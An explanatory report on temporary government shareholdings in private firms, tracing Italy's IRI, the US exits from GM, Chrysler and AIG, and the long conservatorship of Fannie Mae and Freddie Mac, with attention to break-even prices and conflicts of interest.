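# Temporary government stakes in strategic firms: how long they last, how they end, and what they do to the state's incentives

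## What a government stake is and what "temporary" means

A government stake, or state stake, is a holding of shares, or of rights to shares, in a company whose other owners are private. The law that created the Bank of the United States in 1791 gave the federal government 20% of its stock, according to *The Shareholder President*, a law-review article on American state stakes. Most stakes of recent decades began as rescues. In 2008 governments mostly propped up ailing banks. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, they turned to sectors such as aviation and tourism, according to *Equity injections and unforeseen state ownership of enterprises during the COVID‑19 crisis*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Since the 1950s the United States has typically held shares in private companies only during temporary bailouts, according to *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes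 in Private Firms*, from Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

That pattern broke in 2025. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman 2026), a tracker from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, lists 37 deals worth $27.6 billion between January 2025 and the end of July 2026. In one of them, the US government bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which was not collapsing at the time. Proposals made in 2026 would extend the practice to companies that build artificial intelligence.

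Governments that buy stakes in firms during a crisis usually promise to sell them when the crisis passes. Whether they keep the promise depends partly on what they bought and why.

### Kinds of shares and kinds of holder

Ordinary shares (common stock in the United States) carry votes and a claim on the profit left after those with prior claims are paid. If a firm has 1,000 ordinary shares trading at $10 each, a government that buys 100 of them for $1,000 gets a tenth of the votes and a tenth of any dividends the firm pays its shareholders. The government's break-even price, the share price at which a sale would recover what it paid, is $10. If it had paid $5,000 for the same 100 shares, as can happen in a rescue, its break-even price would be $50, and ministers would have a reason to delay selling.

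Preference shares pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and usually carry no votes. If the same government puts $1,000 into preference shares at 5%, it collects $50 a year whether the firm earns $100 or $100,000. The US government used them widely in the financial crisis, taking $200 billion of preference shares and warrants in 707 institutions under a single programme.

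A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. With a warrant for 100 shares at $10, the government gains $500 if the price rises to $15. If the price falls to $5, it lets the warrant lapse and loses nothing. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* explains why governments tend to ask for warrants when they lend. A lender to a troubled firm can lose the whole loan but can never earn more than the interest, and warrants also give it a share of the recovery. Congress insisted on them when it bailed out the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and the government sold them at a profit in 1983. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* points out that many of the recent American "equity stakes" are also warrants attached to ordinary government loans.

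A golden share lets its holder veto listed decisions, whatever fraction of the firm it represents. The holder of one golden share beside the 1,000 ordinary ones could stop the firm from moving its headquarters abroad, but would earn nothing from the share even if profits doubled. The US Treasury holds a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a note from the investment bank Jefferies, ranks it as the most governance-intensive instrument in the current American portfolio.

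The government's potential gain depends on the instrument it holds. With ordinary shares or warrants, it gains when the share price rises. With preference shares, it mostly needs the firm to stay solvent. A golden share gives it power over the firm but no financial reason to want the firm to do well.

The terms that bind the holder matter too. A passive holder has agreed not to seek board seats and to vote as the firm's board recommends on most matters. A passive government with 100 of the 1,000 shares would therefore add its 10% to the board's side in most votes. The US government holds its Intel shares on similar terms. An arm's-length holder is a separate body that manages a state stake so that ministers do not run the firm. For instance, a finance ministry might hand a 40% stake to a company with its own directors, who decide how to vote the shares and when to sell them.

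### Emergency stakes and strategic stakes

A government takes an emergency stake to stop a firm from collapsing, as with General Motors in the financial crisis. It takes a strategic stake in a firm that is not collapsing, because it thinks the firm's survival, location or ownership matters to the nation. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction between the bailouts of 2008 and the "proactive" purchases of 2025.

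The two differ most in how they can end. In December 2009 the US Treasury committed to disposing of its crisis holdings "as soon as practicable". The phrase is loose, but outsiders could test it by checking whether the firm was making money, whether it could borrow without government help, and whether private investors would buy the shares. Once all three were true, a government that still held its stake was breaking its word, or at least needed to explain the delay.

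If a government says it will hold a stake "while the firm matters," outsiders can't check when that condition has ended. As CSIS describes it, the case for the Intel stake is that Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips, while Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced ones. If Intel thrives, it will matter more to the country, and if it struggles, selling the stake might hand the company to a foreign buyer or hasten the closure of its plants. Either way, the government would still have a reason to hold the stake, whatever the share price. The Intel deal set no timeline for exit, and its rationale doesn't imply one.

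This contrast has exceptions. A crisis can drag on, and a firm can recover long before its shares reach the break-even price, so ministers must either sell promptly at a loss they have to defend or hold on. A government can also set an end point for a strategic stake, such as a date, a price or the completion of a factory. The OECD's *Supporting businesses in financial distress to avoid insolvency during the COVID-19 crisis* urged governments to set terms that give both sides strong incentives to end the stake. Such terms are hard to design because one term can affect the two sides differently. Preference shares whose dividend rises from 5% to 10% after three years encourage the firm to buy the government out, but they also pay the government more for staying.

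A government exits when its whole stake, including any special rights, has been sold or cancelled, so one that sells all its ordinary shares but keeps a golden share has not exited.

### Regulator, investor and politician

When a government buys shares in a firm, it becomes an investor in a company it already regulates, and the officials who make the decisions are politicians or answer to politicians. *The Shareholder President* illustrates the problem with an invented company, ChemCo, whose largest shareholder is the federal government. A whistleblower tells the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its best-selling cleaning product causes cancer, and the commission opens an investigation. A ChemCo executive complains to the White House, where the president is months from an election and has been boasting about the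 investment. The president tells the commission's chairman to close the case or lose his job, and the chairman closes it.

The worry is that a state will go easy on a firm to protect the value of its stake. Officials might do this less openly than ChemCo's president did, by favouring the firm over its competitors, or by rescuing it again with no wider emergency to justify the cost, because letting it fail would embarrass whoever made the deal. CSIS gives export controls as an example of the conflict, since the same government decides what the whole chip industry may sell abroad and owns part of one chipmaker.

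The opposite worry is that the state will use its position to push the firm to serve politicians rather than the business, for example by building a plant in a marginal district or employing people it does not need. Ministers may not have to ask, since a firm that hopes for favorable treatment from its regulators can volunteer.

The same firm can carry political burdens and have the state cover its overspending. *Hardening a Soft Budget Constraint Through 'Upward Devolution' to a Supranational Institution* (Bertero and Rondi, 2002) studies Italian state firms and starts from the idea of a soft budget constraint, in which the owner sets financial limits but pays when the firm breaks them. State owners are prone to this because they have goals besides profit, such as employment and regional growth. Managers notice that the limits are not enforced and overspend, and they and the politicians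 can end up collaborating to win votes.

The safeguards address different worries. CSIS takes some comfort from Intel's passive terms, which restrain a government that wants to push the firm around through its votes. Those terms do not stop a regulator from going easy on the firm. For that, *The Shareholder President* looks to independent regulators, whose heads ministers cannot direct or freely dismiss. An independent chairman could have taken the president's call without changing course. The article was written when the 1935 precedent protecting such officials still formally stood. It predicts that the Supreme Court will soon abandon that precedent, and its pessimism about the Intel stake rests largely on this prediction.

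### Three questions for every stake

Did the stake end, and if so, how does the end date compare with what the government promised? How did the government sell its shares? How did it treat the firm while it held them?

The method of sale affects more than the price. A government can sell gradually on the stock market, offer shares to the public in one go, or let the firm buy its own shares back. It can also sell a large block to another company in the same industry. In that case it picks the firm's next owner and may then have to judge, as competition regulator, whether the merger it arranged is lawful.

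The question about treatment is the hardest to answer. The best evidence of bias would be testimony or internal letters showing that officials weighed the value of the state's shares when they dropped a case, granted a licence or loosened a rule, but such evidence seldom becomes public. Without it, one can check whether a regulator was gentler with the firm than with rivals in which the state had no shares, or gentler during the years of ownership than before and after. A sign that the state pushed the firm is that, after ministers asked, the firm did something costly that its directors had resisted.

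Even if a government clearly treats the firms it partly owns differently from others, the shares may not be the reason, because governments buy into firms they already want to protect. The US government had promised Intel most of the money as a grant before it asked for shares in return. The effect of ownership is only the favour a firm receives beyond what it would have received without the state as a shareholder.

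This is also why a firm's success while the state owns part of it is not evidence of bias. New capital is meant to help the firm, private investors may follow the government in, as they did at Intel, and the whole industry may have recovered. The share price may also rise because markets believe the state will not let the firm fail, even if officials do nothing. Poor results are not evidence against bias either, since a soft budget constraint predicts both favouritism and losses.

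Some American government stakes are hard to examine. Unlisted firms file no public securities reports on the government's holding, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Federal budget rules record a share purchase as spending but provide very little means of recording what the government gets back.

### An early case: Italy's IRI

In January 1933 the Italian government set up the Institute for Industrial Reconstruction (IRI) to save the country's three most important banks, which held many industrial shares that nobody wanted to buy. IRI bought the shares at about 60% above market value. Because the companies and the banks owned each other, it ended up owning 94% of two of the banks and 78% of the third. *Bank Nationalizations of the 1930s in Italy* (Russo 2012) reports that IRI was meant to last only until it had finished this work,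 and that it was instructed to sell to private investors as quickly and profitably as it could.

IRI sold almost 37% of the value of its shares and loans before it slowed down. The Senate committee report *Aumento del Fondo di dotazione dell'Istituto per la ricostruzione industriale* (Senato della Repubblica, 1951) records that it sold small and medium-sized firms, including its entire textile holding, but kept most of its steel, engineering and shipping firms, because buying them required large amounts of private capital or meant heavy risk. In June 1937, after the crisis that had justified the emergency stake had eased, a decree made IRI permanent. Toninelli and Vasta (2010), in *Boundaries and governance of Italian state-owned enterprise*, attribute the change to the lack of private buyers and to a new climate of rearmament and economic self-sufficiency.

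For some years the state was a restrained owner. Russo finds no political interference in the banks' business decisions at first, and IRI gave its own firms no special privileges. Later IRI's managers used the banks to steer credit towards favoured industries, and from the 1960s pressure from political parties hurt its performance. Much of the later discipline came from outside. Bertero and Rondi credit European rules on government deficits and state aid to companies, which made it harder for Rome to keep paying in the late 1980s. The government turned IRI into a joint-stock company in 1992, and its operating companies went to new owners over the following years. According to Italy's state auditors, the Corte dei conti (2001), IRI entered liquidation on 1 July 2000, more than 67 years after it was created as a temporary measure. Fintecna, a state-owned company, absorbed what was left in 2002,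 according to its *Historical milestones*.

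## General Motors, Chrysler and AIG: American rescue stakes that ended

The stakes that the United States took in General Motors (GM), Chrysler and the insurer American International Group (AIG) during the financial crisis of 2008 all ended within five years, whereas IRI outlived the crisis that created it by more than six decades. The US government lost money on the two carmakers and made money on AIG.

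### How the government came to own them

AIG was the first of the three to be rescued. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, lent it $85 billion to stop it from failing, days after the government took control of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In return, AIG issued preference shares that, unusually, carried 79.9% of the votes. Davidoff (2011) explains in *Uncomfortable Embrace* that the stake was kept below 80% because at that level the government would have had to count AIG's liabilities as its own.

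The next month Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets held by "financial firms". The law largely kept the courts out of the Treasury's decisions, and Congress relied instead on the watchdogs that *The Shareholder President* lists. An oversight board reviewed the Treasury's use of its powers, and a congressional panel reported every thirty days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, monitored the programme, and a special inspector general could audit and investigate it. Congress also released the money in stages. The Intel purchase of 2025 came with no comparable safeguards.

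The law that created TARP did not mention manufacturers. In December 2008 the House passed a separate bill to lend to GM and Chrysler, but the Senate did not act on it, so the Bush administration used TARP money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). Congress wrote the law's safeguards, but it never approved the use of the money that produced the government's best-known stake.

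GM received $13.4 billion that December and another $6 billion in the spring. President Obama rejected its recovery plan at the end of March 2009 and gave it two months to write a tougher one. Some creditors refused the new terms, and GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1. The Treasury lent a further $30.1 billion to fund it during bankruptcy, and after 40 days a new company took over most of its assets. The Treasury exchanged most of its loans for 60.8% of the new GM's ordinary shares, because loans on that scale would have made GM's recovery harder. It also kept a $6.7 billion loan and $2.1 billion of preference shares. The other owners were a health-care trust for retired members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) union, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old company's bondholders.

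Chrysler received $10.9 billion, mostly as loans, and the Treasury took only 9.9% of its ordinary shares. The administration thought Chrysler too weak to survive alone and brought in the Italian carmaker Fiat to manage it, giving Fiat 20% of the company for no cash.

AIG repeatedly needed more money, and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury eventually committed a total of $182.3 billion. A restructuring in early 2011 left the Treasury with 1.655 billion ordinary shares, 92% of the company.

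### Selling General Motors

The Treasury had put $49.5 billion into GM, excluding some smaller programmes for suppliers and warranties. GAO's *Treasury's Exit from GM and Chrysler Highlights Competing Goals* (2011) calculates the share price it needed to recover that money. GM repaid $6.8 billion in loans and bought back the preference shares for $2.1 billion. That left $40.6 billion to recover from about 912 million ordinary shares, which the Treasury had to sell for about $45 each to break even.

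In November 2010 GM sold shares to the public for the first time since its bankruptcy, and the Treasury sold 412 million of its shares at $33 each, receiving $13.5 billion after fees. It still had $27.1 billion to recover from its remaining 500 million shares, a break-even price of about $54 per share. The U.S. Treasury's *General Motors Repays Taxpayers $2.1 Billion, Completing Repurchase of Treasury Preferred Stock* also counts $0.8 billion of interest and dividends, which lowers the break-even price to about $53. Selling any share below the break-even price raises the price that the remaining shares must reach.

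| Stage | Left to recover | Shares left | Break-even price | What the Treasury got next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the November 2010 flotation | $40.6bn | 912m | about $45 | $33 |
| After the flotation | $27.1bn | 500m | about $54 | $27.50 |
| After the December 2012 buyback | about $21bn | 300m | about $70 | at most $38.32 |

The Treasury could have waited to sell, but its officials told GAO that they wanted to signal that the government meant to leave, and that investors were keen on carmakers at the time. Ford's share price had risen almost 50% since the end of August. The officials also worried that the old GM's bondholders would soon receive their shares and sell them. The banks first expected a price of $26 to $29 and raised it after receiving many orders. The shares averaged $34.03 over the following month, so the Treasury had not sold them cheaply relative to the market at the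 time. It differed from a private seller in asking the banks to focus on North American investors.

The Treasury then sold nothing for two years, although its promise not to sell for the first 180 days expired in May 2011. By May 2012 the stake had become an election issue, with the administration "holding on tightly" while the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, urged a sale, as Levin reported in *Time for America to cash out of GM?* (2012). The Treasury announced its next sale on December 19, 2012, six weeks after Obama won. The timing could reflect a wish to avoid booking a loss before the election, or hope for a better price. If officials were waiting for a better price, they were disappointed, since the shares had closed at $25.49 the day before the announcement.

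In December 2012, GM bought back 200 million shares from the Treasury at $27.50 each, about 8% above the market price, and the Treasury said it would sell its other 300 million within 12 to 15 months. Krisher, in *GM to buy back 200M shares as part of gov't exit* (2012), put the break-even price on those remaining shares at about $70. Nobody expected GM's stock to reach that price. The Treasury sold through trading plans written in advance, so officials did not choose the moment of each sale. It sold the last shares on December 9, 2013, ahead of its deadline.

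The Treasury sold its ordinary GM shares for about $29.2 billion, an average of $32 each. The Congressional Research Service puts the final shortfall on GM at $10.5 billion, after counting interest and dividends. Selling over three years did not increase the proceeds. Selling all 912 million shares at the flotation price of $33 would have raised slightly more, though the market could hardly have absorbed them all at once. Waiting a little longer would not have eliminated the loss either. GM's shares reached nearly $42 later that December, but if the Treasury had kept all 500 million shares it held after the flotation and sold them at that peak, it would still have been more than $5 billion short.

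### Chrysler and AIG

The Treasury left Chrysler first. In May 2011 the company repaid loans that were not fully due until 2017. By then new shares issued to Fiat had diluted the government's stake to about 6%. Fiat bought that stake on July 21, 2011 for $500 million, and paid another $60 million for the Treasury's right to buy some of the union trust's shares. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TARP Assistance for Chrysler*, the government got back about $9.6 billion of its $10.9 billion. Holding out for the rest made little sense, because GAO had estimated that Chrysler would need a market value of about $41 billion for the Treasury to break even, and it was worth an estimated $37 billion when Daimler merged with it in 1998. The sale, to another company in the industry, helped Fiat reach 58.5% ownership of Chrysler by the end of the year. The government had picked Chrysler's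 next owner in 2009, when it gave Fiat the management.

AIG's shares were easier to sell because the Treasury had paid less for them relative to their market price. The Treasury counted its cost as $47.5 billion for 1.655 billion shares, so it broke even at about $28.70 a share. It sold 200 million shares at about $29 in its first offering, in May 2011, and made five more offerings by December 2012. In the largest, in September 2012, it sold 637 million shares for $20.7 billion. Across all six it received an average of $31.18 a share, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*, and it never sold below cost. The Treasury completed its exit on March 1, 2013, when AIG paid about $25 million for the remaining warrants.

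The U.S. Treasury reports an overall gain of $22.7 billion on AIG. The Treasury made $5 billion of that on its shares, $4.1 billion from ordinary shares and $0.9 billion from preference shares. The Federal Reserve made the other $17.7 billion, more than half of it from mortgage-related assets it had bought from AIG and its trading partners, and most of the rest from its loans. The overall gain is the money received minus the money paid out, and it doesn't account for the government's cost of borrowing or the risk it took. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about GM, where including those costs would increase the loss.

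### What pushed the Treasury out

The Obama administration called itself a "reluctant shareholder". In July 2009 it published principles for its stakes in carmakers. It would exit as soon as practicable, seek the best return, strengthen the companies, and manage the shares in a hands-off way, voting only on matters such as choosing directors and approving mergers. GAO thought the goals reasonable but noted that the first two compete, since waiting to sell might raise the price. Treasury officials admitted that they had no formula for balancing them. The Treasury secretary used his judgment to decide how many shares to sell in the flotation.

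GM officials told GAO that the Treasury had kept to its hands-off rule, acting like any other large shareholder and not interfering in their decisions. At AIG the Federal Reserve went further and put its shares in a trust, run by three trustees with full power to vote and sell them. Davidoff doubts that this kept the government at a distance. Treasury officials met AIG's executives regularly, and the Treasury or the Federal Reserve repeatedly had directors and top managers replaced. He also thinks the government gave up too much formal control and should have kept the power to replace a majority of each board in case informal influence failed. Lacking that power did no harm because the market recovered in time. If Davidoff is right, the hands-off principle was partly for show, and the government's influence was harder for outsiders to see than votes would have been.

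Watchdogs also pushed for an exit. In November 2009, GAO told the Treasury to set criteria for when and how it would sell. The special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP) criticized executive pay. TARP limited what rescued firms could pay their executives, and a Treasury official known as the special master, or "pay czar", set the pay of the top 25 people at the firms that had taken the most help. In January 2013, SIGTARP published *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies*. The Treasury insisted in its *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report* (2013) that it had limited excessive pay. GM's managers, meanwhile, complained that the Treasury was too strict.

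GM's managers had been complaining about the pay limits for years. The company's filing for its 2010 flotation listed the limits as something that could hold it back, as Barr noted in *GM filing carps about TARP* (2010). That December its chief executive, Dan Akerson, said in a speech reported by CBS News that GM was starting to lose people. Akerson also had a personal interest, and Fortune's *Inside the kerfuffle over GM CEO’s pay package* (2013) estimated that he might earn $25 million or $30 million a year, instead of $9 million, once the Treasury had sold its stake. Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, objected to Akerson's pay because taxpayers still stood to lose money on GM.

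State ownership earned GM the nickname "Government Motors", and its finance chief, Dan Ammann, told reporters in December 2012 that the company's market research showed the ownership was holding down sales. GM wanted the government out, however, and the sales figures do little to confirm his claim. GM's share of the American market for cars and light trucks fell from 19.9% in 2009 to 17.9% in 2013, but GM had dropped half of its eight brands in the restructuring. Over the same period Chrysler, which had also taken rescue money, rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. Investors do seem to have cared, as GM officials told GAO that government involvement was among the main concerns investors raised before the flotation.

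Apart from any sales it lost because of the label, GM had practical reasons to pay above the market price for its own shares. The 2012 buyback ended a ban on owning corporate jets and a requirement that GM build a certain proportion of its vehicles in the United States. The pay limits stayed until the Treasury had sold all its shares. Unlike IRI's firms, GM had managers who wanted the state to sell and private investors willing to buy. At least after the election, the administration also had a political reason to sell, because it would have to defend the loss only once instead of continuing to defend the stake. Issa and a colleague attacked the loss on the day of the final sale, in the House Oversight Committee's *Issa and Jordan Statement on Treasury Exit of GM Stock* (2013), but by then they could campaign only against the precedent.

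### The tax notices

The best-documented favour to the rescued firms was a tax break. An American company that loses money in one year can deduct the loss from later profits and pay less tax. To stop profitable firms from buying failing ones just for their losses, section 382 of the tax code limits the use of old losses once ownership of a company changes by more than 50 percentage points within three years.

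The new GM inherited about $45 billion of past losses and other deductions from the old one. Ramseyer (2011), in *Can the Treasury Exempt its Own Companies from Tax?*, values them at about $18 billion. Selling the Treasury's 61% to the public would have shifted ownership by more than 50 percentage points. Under section 382 of the tax code, GM would then have lost most of the benefit, and buyers would have paid less for the shares. The Treasury issued a series of notices declaring that section 382 did not apply to the government's own purchases and sales of shares in GM, AIG and Citigroup.

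Ramseyer, a law professor, and Rasmusen, an economist, argue in the paper of that name that the Treasury had no legal authority for the notices. The tax code contains no exception for shares that the government owns. They also charge that the notices moved money to the UAW, a large donor to the president's party, through its health trust's shares in GM. They say the notices hid part of the cost of the rescue because few people understand section 382.

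Emily McMahon, the Treasury's acting head of tax policy, defended the tax break in *Just the Facts*. She argued that Congress had written section 382 to stop trade in tax losses, and that the government, which pays no tax, had no use for them. She added that the policy began under President Bush, and that stripping the rescued firms of their losses would have weakened them. The economist Efraim Benmelech accepted that the Treasury was both shareholder and rule-maker, but doubted that the tax break was bad value. Benmelech (2011) argued that without it GM would probably not have emerged from bankruptcy, a federal insurer would have had to cover much of its pension bill, and more of its retirees would have turned to public health insurance.

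The tax break was a poor investment for the government. If it was worth the full $18 billion and the share price reflected all of it, the Treasury gave up $18 billion in future tax while its 60.8% stake gained about $11 billion in value. The other $7 billion went to the remaining shareholders, including more than $3 billion to the union trust, which owned 17.5%. The notices therefore improved the figure people were watching, the government's gain or loss on its shares, by giving up future tax. On the same assumptions, the government's loss on GM was closer to $28 billion than $10.5 billion, and some of its gain on AIG also came from forgone tax. This calculation assumes that GM would have survived to pay the tax, which Benmelech disputes.

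Treasury officials did not invent the policy to lift GM's share price, since the first notice dates from October 2008, before GM had received any rescue money. They issued the last of the four in December 2009, when the Treasury owned most of the company, but no internal letter has come to light showing that anyone considered the share price. Still, the exemption depended on state ownership in a way that most alleged favours do not. A private investor who had rescued GM and then sold 61% of it would have triggered the limit. The department that granted the exemption was also the one selling the shares.

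### Dealers, plants and the Volt

The opposite worry, that politicians would interfere in the firm's decisions, also has some support in the GM case. GM planned to cut its American dealerships from 6,246 in 2008 to 3,605 by the end of 2010. Dealers are local businesses with support in Congress, and a spending law passed in late 2009 gave those that GM and Chrysler had dropped a right to binding arbitration. GM finished 2010 with 4,458 dealers, 853 more than planned. Its officials told GAO that this was because of the arbitration and because GM had reconsidered some of the cuts itself. Congress could have passed the law even if the Treasury had owned no shares, but the law applied only to the two rescued firms.

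Members of Congress also lobbied GM over particular sites. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the rescue, persuaded the company to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. The administration wrote its own aims into the deals. Besides setting the rule on American production at GM, it let Fiat increase its stake in Chrysler by meeting targets that included building a fuel-efficient engine in the United States.

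Despite this, GM cut its American plants from 47 in 2008 to 40 in 2010 and its American workforce from about 91,000 to about 77,000. It closed or idled plants in Michigan and Ohio, both swing states, which a government intent on using GM's payroll to win votes would have tried to avoid.

At a hearing in January 2012, House Republicans accused the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, of keeping quiet about a fire to protect GM and its plug-in hybrid, the Chevrolet Volt. The government owned more than a quarter of GM's shares, and the president had championed the car. The agency had crash-tested a Volt in May 2011, and the parked wreck caught fire three weeks later. The public learned of the fire only in November, from press reports, and the agency then opened a formal investigation. The agency's head, David Strickland, denied the accusation. He said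 his engineers had needed those months to find out why the battery had burned, and that he would have warned drivers at once if they had been in immediate danger. The agency closed the investigation in January without finding a defect, and GM strengthened the structure around the battery.

Five months was a long time for the agency to say nothing about a fire, but no evidence emerged that anyone there had the government's shares in mind. The Volt was too new a kind of car to allow much comparison with the agency's treatment of rival makers. The administration also wanted electric cars to succeed for reasons unrelated to its stake. But the shares certainly made the suspicion plausible, because the agency was not an independent regulator and its head served an administration that was trying to sell them.

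### Why courts could do little

If a private investor with the government's 61% stake in GM had made the company keep an unprofitable factory open to please his friends, the other shareholders could have sued him under the law of Delaware, where GM and most other large American companies are registered. That law restrains a controlling shareholder whose aims differ from those of the smaller ones. *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) examines how this changes when the state is in control. Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing the federal government without its consent. In a companion article on Delaware, Kahan and Rock explain that shareholders could therefore bring a case against the government or its agents only in federal court. Federal law displaced Delaware's protections and provided almost none of its own.

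Kahan and Rock also reviewed the devices governments have used to keep politics out of such holdings, including non-voting shares, independent directors, trusts like AIG's, and separate companies to manage the stake. They found that none of these robustly protects the other shareholders. Because they expected little help from the rules or the courts, they saw two options, inventing new ways to hold a government shareholder accountable or ending government control quickly. The Treasury eventually sold its stakes.

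## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: control taken in 2008

The US government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, a few days before it rescued AIG, and still controlled both in December 2026, more than 18 years later. It had sold its last shares in General Motors, Chrysler and AIG by the end of 2013. *The Shareholder President* describes the government as having disposed of its crisis holdings once the emergency passed, which is true of the carmakers and AIG but not of the two mortgage companies.

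### What the firms do and who runs them

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and don't lend to home buyers themselves. When a bank lends a family $300,000, it can sell the loan to Fannie Mae, which pools it with similar loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The bank gets its money back and can lend again. If the family stops paying, Fannie Mae makes up the shortfall to the investors. Fannie Mae charges a fee for this guarantee and reports that such fees are its main source of revenue. Freddie Mac works the same way. Together they guarantee about $7.8 trillion of mortgages, nearly half of US residential mortgage debt.

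According to Columbia Business School, the Roosevelt administration set up Fannie Mae in 1938 to revive a housing market wrecked by the Depression, and the firm passed to private shareholders in 1968. Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. The government had made no formal promise to pay the firms' debts, but investors assumed that it would, so both could borrow more cheaply than other financial companies. Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* calls this assumed backing an "implicit guarantee".

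In 2008 house prices fell, borrowers defaulted, and the firms' losses depleted their capital. On September 6 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship, a legal process in which a regulator runs a firm to preserve its assets and make it sound again. Receivership, the harsher alternative, winds a firm up. Private investors kept their shares, but the FHFA took over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. The directors now owe their duties to the FHFA alone. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called the arrangement a "time out" while politicians decided what the firms should become. The conservatorship has no end date.

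### The terms of 2008

The Treasury promised to put in money, at first up to $100 billion per firm, whenever either firm's debts exceeded its assets. In return, each firm gave the Treasury $1 billion of senior preference shares, which rank ahead of all other shares, and a warrant to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares for almost nothing. The Treasury has never used the warrants.

Every dollar a firm drew added a dollar to the Treasury's claim, the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything. The firm owed a 10% dividend on the whole claim each year. GM later bought the Treasury out, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not do so while the promise of support lasted.

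By mid-2012 the Treasury's combined claim on the two firms had reached about $189 billion, and the dividend on it was $18.9 billion a year. In bad quarters the firms drew money from the Treasury to pay this dividend. Each draw increased the claim, so a firm that drew $10 billion to pay a dividend added $1 billion to its annual dividend.

### The profit sweep

On August 17, 2012, the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with the "net worth sweep." From January 2013, each firm had to pay the Treasury every quarter all of its net worth (assets minus debts) above a $3 billion reserve, which was to shrink to zero by 2018. In a quarter without profit, the firm would owe nothing.

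The first year turned out to be extremely profitable.

| 2013 | Treasury's claim | Dividend at 10% | Paid under the sweep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | $117.1bn | $11.7bn | $82.5bn | $70.8bn |
| Freddie Mac | $72.3bn | $7.2bn | $47.6bn | $40.4bn |
| Both | about $189bn | $18.9bn | $130.1bn | $111.2bn |

More than half of the $130 billion was a one-off. Like GM, the firms had large past losses to set against future tax, and accounting rules let a company count such deductions as an asset only when it expects enough profit to use them. In 2013 both firms concluded that they would earn enough. That added about $74 billion to their net worth on paper, and the sweep required them to pay that amount to the Treasury in cash. Without this accounting gain they would have paid about $56 billion, still roughly three times the old dividend.

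The government said the sweep ended the circle of borrowing to pay dividends, which was using up the Treasury's promised support. This was partly right, although the 2008 terms already let a firm skip the cash payment and add the dividend to the Treasury's claim, at 12%. Shareholders pointed to the timing, since both firms had reported profits earlier that month. The Treasury also announced that the firms would not be able to rebuild their capital and return to the market in their old form, which ruled out the restoration a conservator is supposed to pursue.

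Freddie Mac (2026) reports paying $119.7 billion in total dividends and drawing $71.6 billion. Fannie Mae has paid about $181 billion and drawn $120 billion. Together they have paid $301 billion and drawn $191 billion. Because the payments were dividends, none of them reduced the Treasury's claim. If the Treasury had counted the extra $111 billion of 2013 as repayment, its claim would have fallen to about $78 billion that year. But the dividends also had to compensate the Treasury for risk. It had promised support that no private investor would have offered in 2008, and it waived a separate fee that the agreement allowed it to charge for that promise.

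### What shareholders won in court

Investors who had bought or kept the firms' private shares sued. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court rejected their main claim, that the FHFA had exceeded its powers as conservator. The 2008 law lets the agency act in its own interest, and so in the public's, even when that is not best for the firm. It also bars courts from interfering with the agency's use of those powers. Kahan and Rock had warned ten years earlier that shareholders could expect little help against a government that controlled their firm.

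The shareholders did win on a second point. The Court held that it was unconstitutional to let the president remove the FHFA's director only for good cause, and President Biden replaced the director the same day. The shareholders had sued to protect themselves from the government, but their lawsuit ended the independence of the regulator that was running their firms. Since March 2025 the director, Bill Pulte, has also chaired Fannie Mae's board.

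Shareholders won on a narrower claim in August 2023, when a federal jury in Washington found that the sweep had breached the duty of good faith implied in their contracts and awarded them $612 million. The jury based the damages on the fall in share prices when the sweep became public. The award was about half of one percent of the extra money the Treasury collected in 2013 alone.

### A useful thing to own

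The sweep payments went into the general budget. In June 2013 Fannie Mae sent the Treasury $59.4 billion, which helped the government keep paying its bills that summer without exceeding its legal borrowing limit.

Congress had already used the firms to raise money. In December 2011 it paid for two more months of a temporary payroll tax cut by making them raise their guarantee fees by a tenth of a percentage point and pass the money to the Treasury. On a $300,000 mortgage that is about $300 in the first year. The increase was to last ten years, but in 2021 Congress extended it to 2032 to help pay for an infrastructure law. In the second quarter of 2026 it cost Fannie Mae $851 million (Fannie Mae, *Form 10-Q*, 2026) and Freddie Mac $759 million (Freddie Mac, *Form 10-Q*, 2026), a combined $6.4 billion or so at an annual rate. None of this money covers the risk of default. Congress could have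 put such a charge on private firms, but they would have fought it, and the FHFA had barred Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from lobbying when it took them over.

The sweep also left the firms without capital to absorb losses. When Congress cut the corporate tax rate in December 2017, the firms' past losses became less valuable as tax deductions, and they had to draw another $4 billion from the Treasury to cover what was mainly an accounting loss. In 2019 the government let them start keeping their profits.

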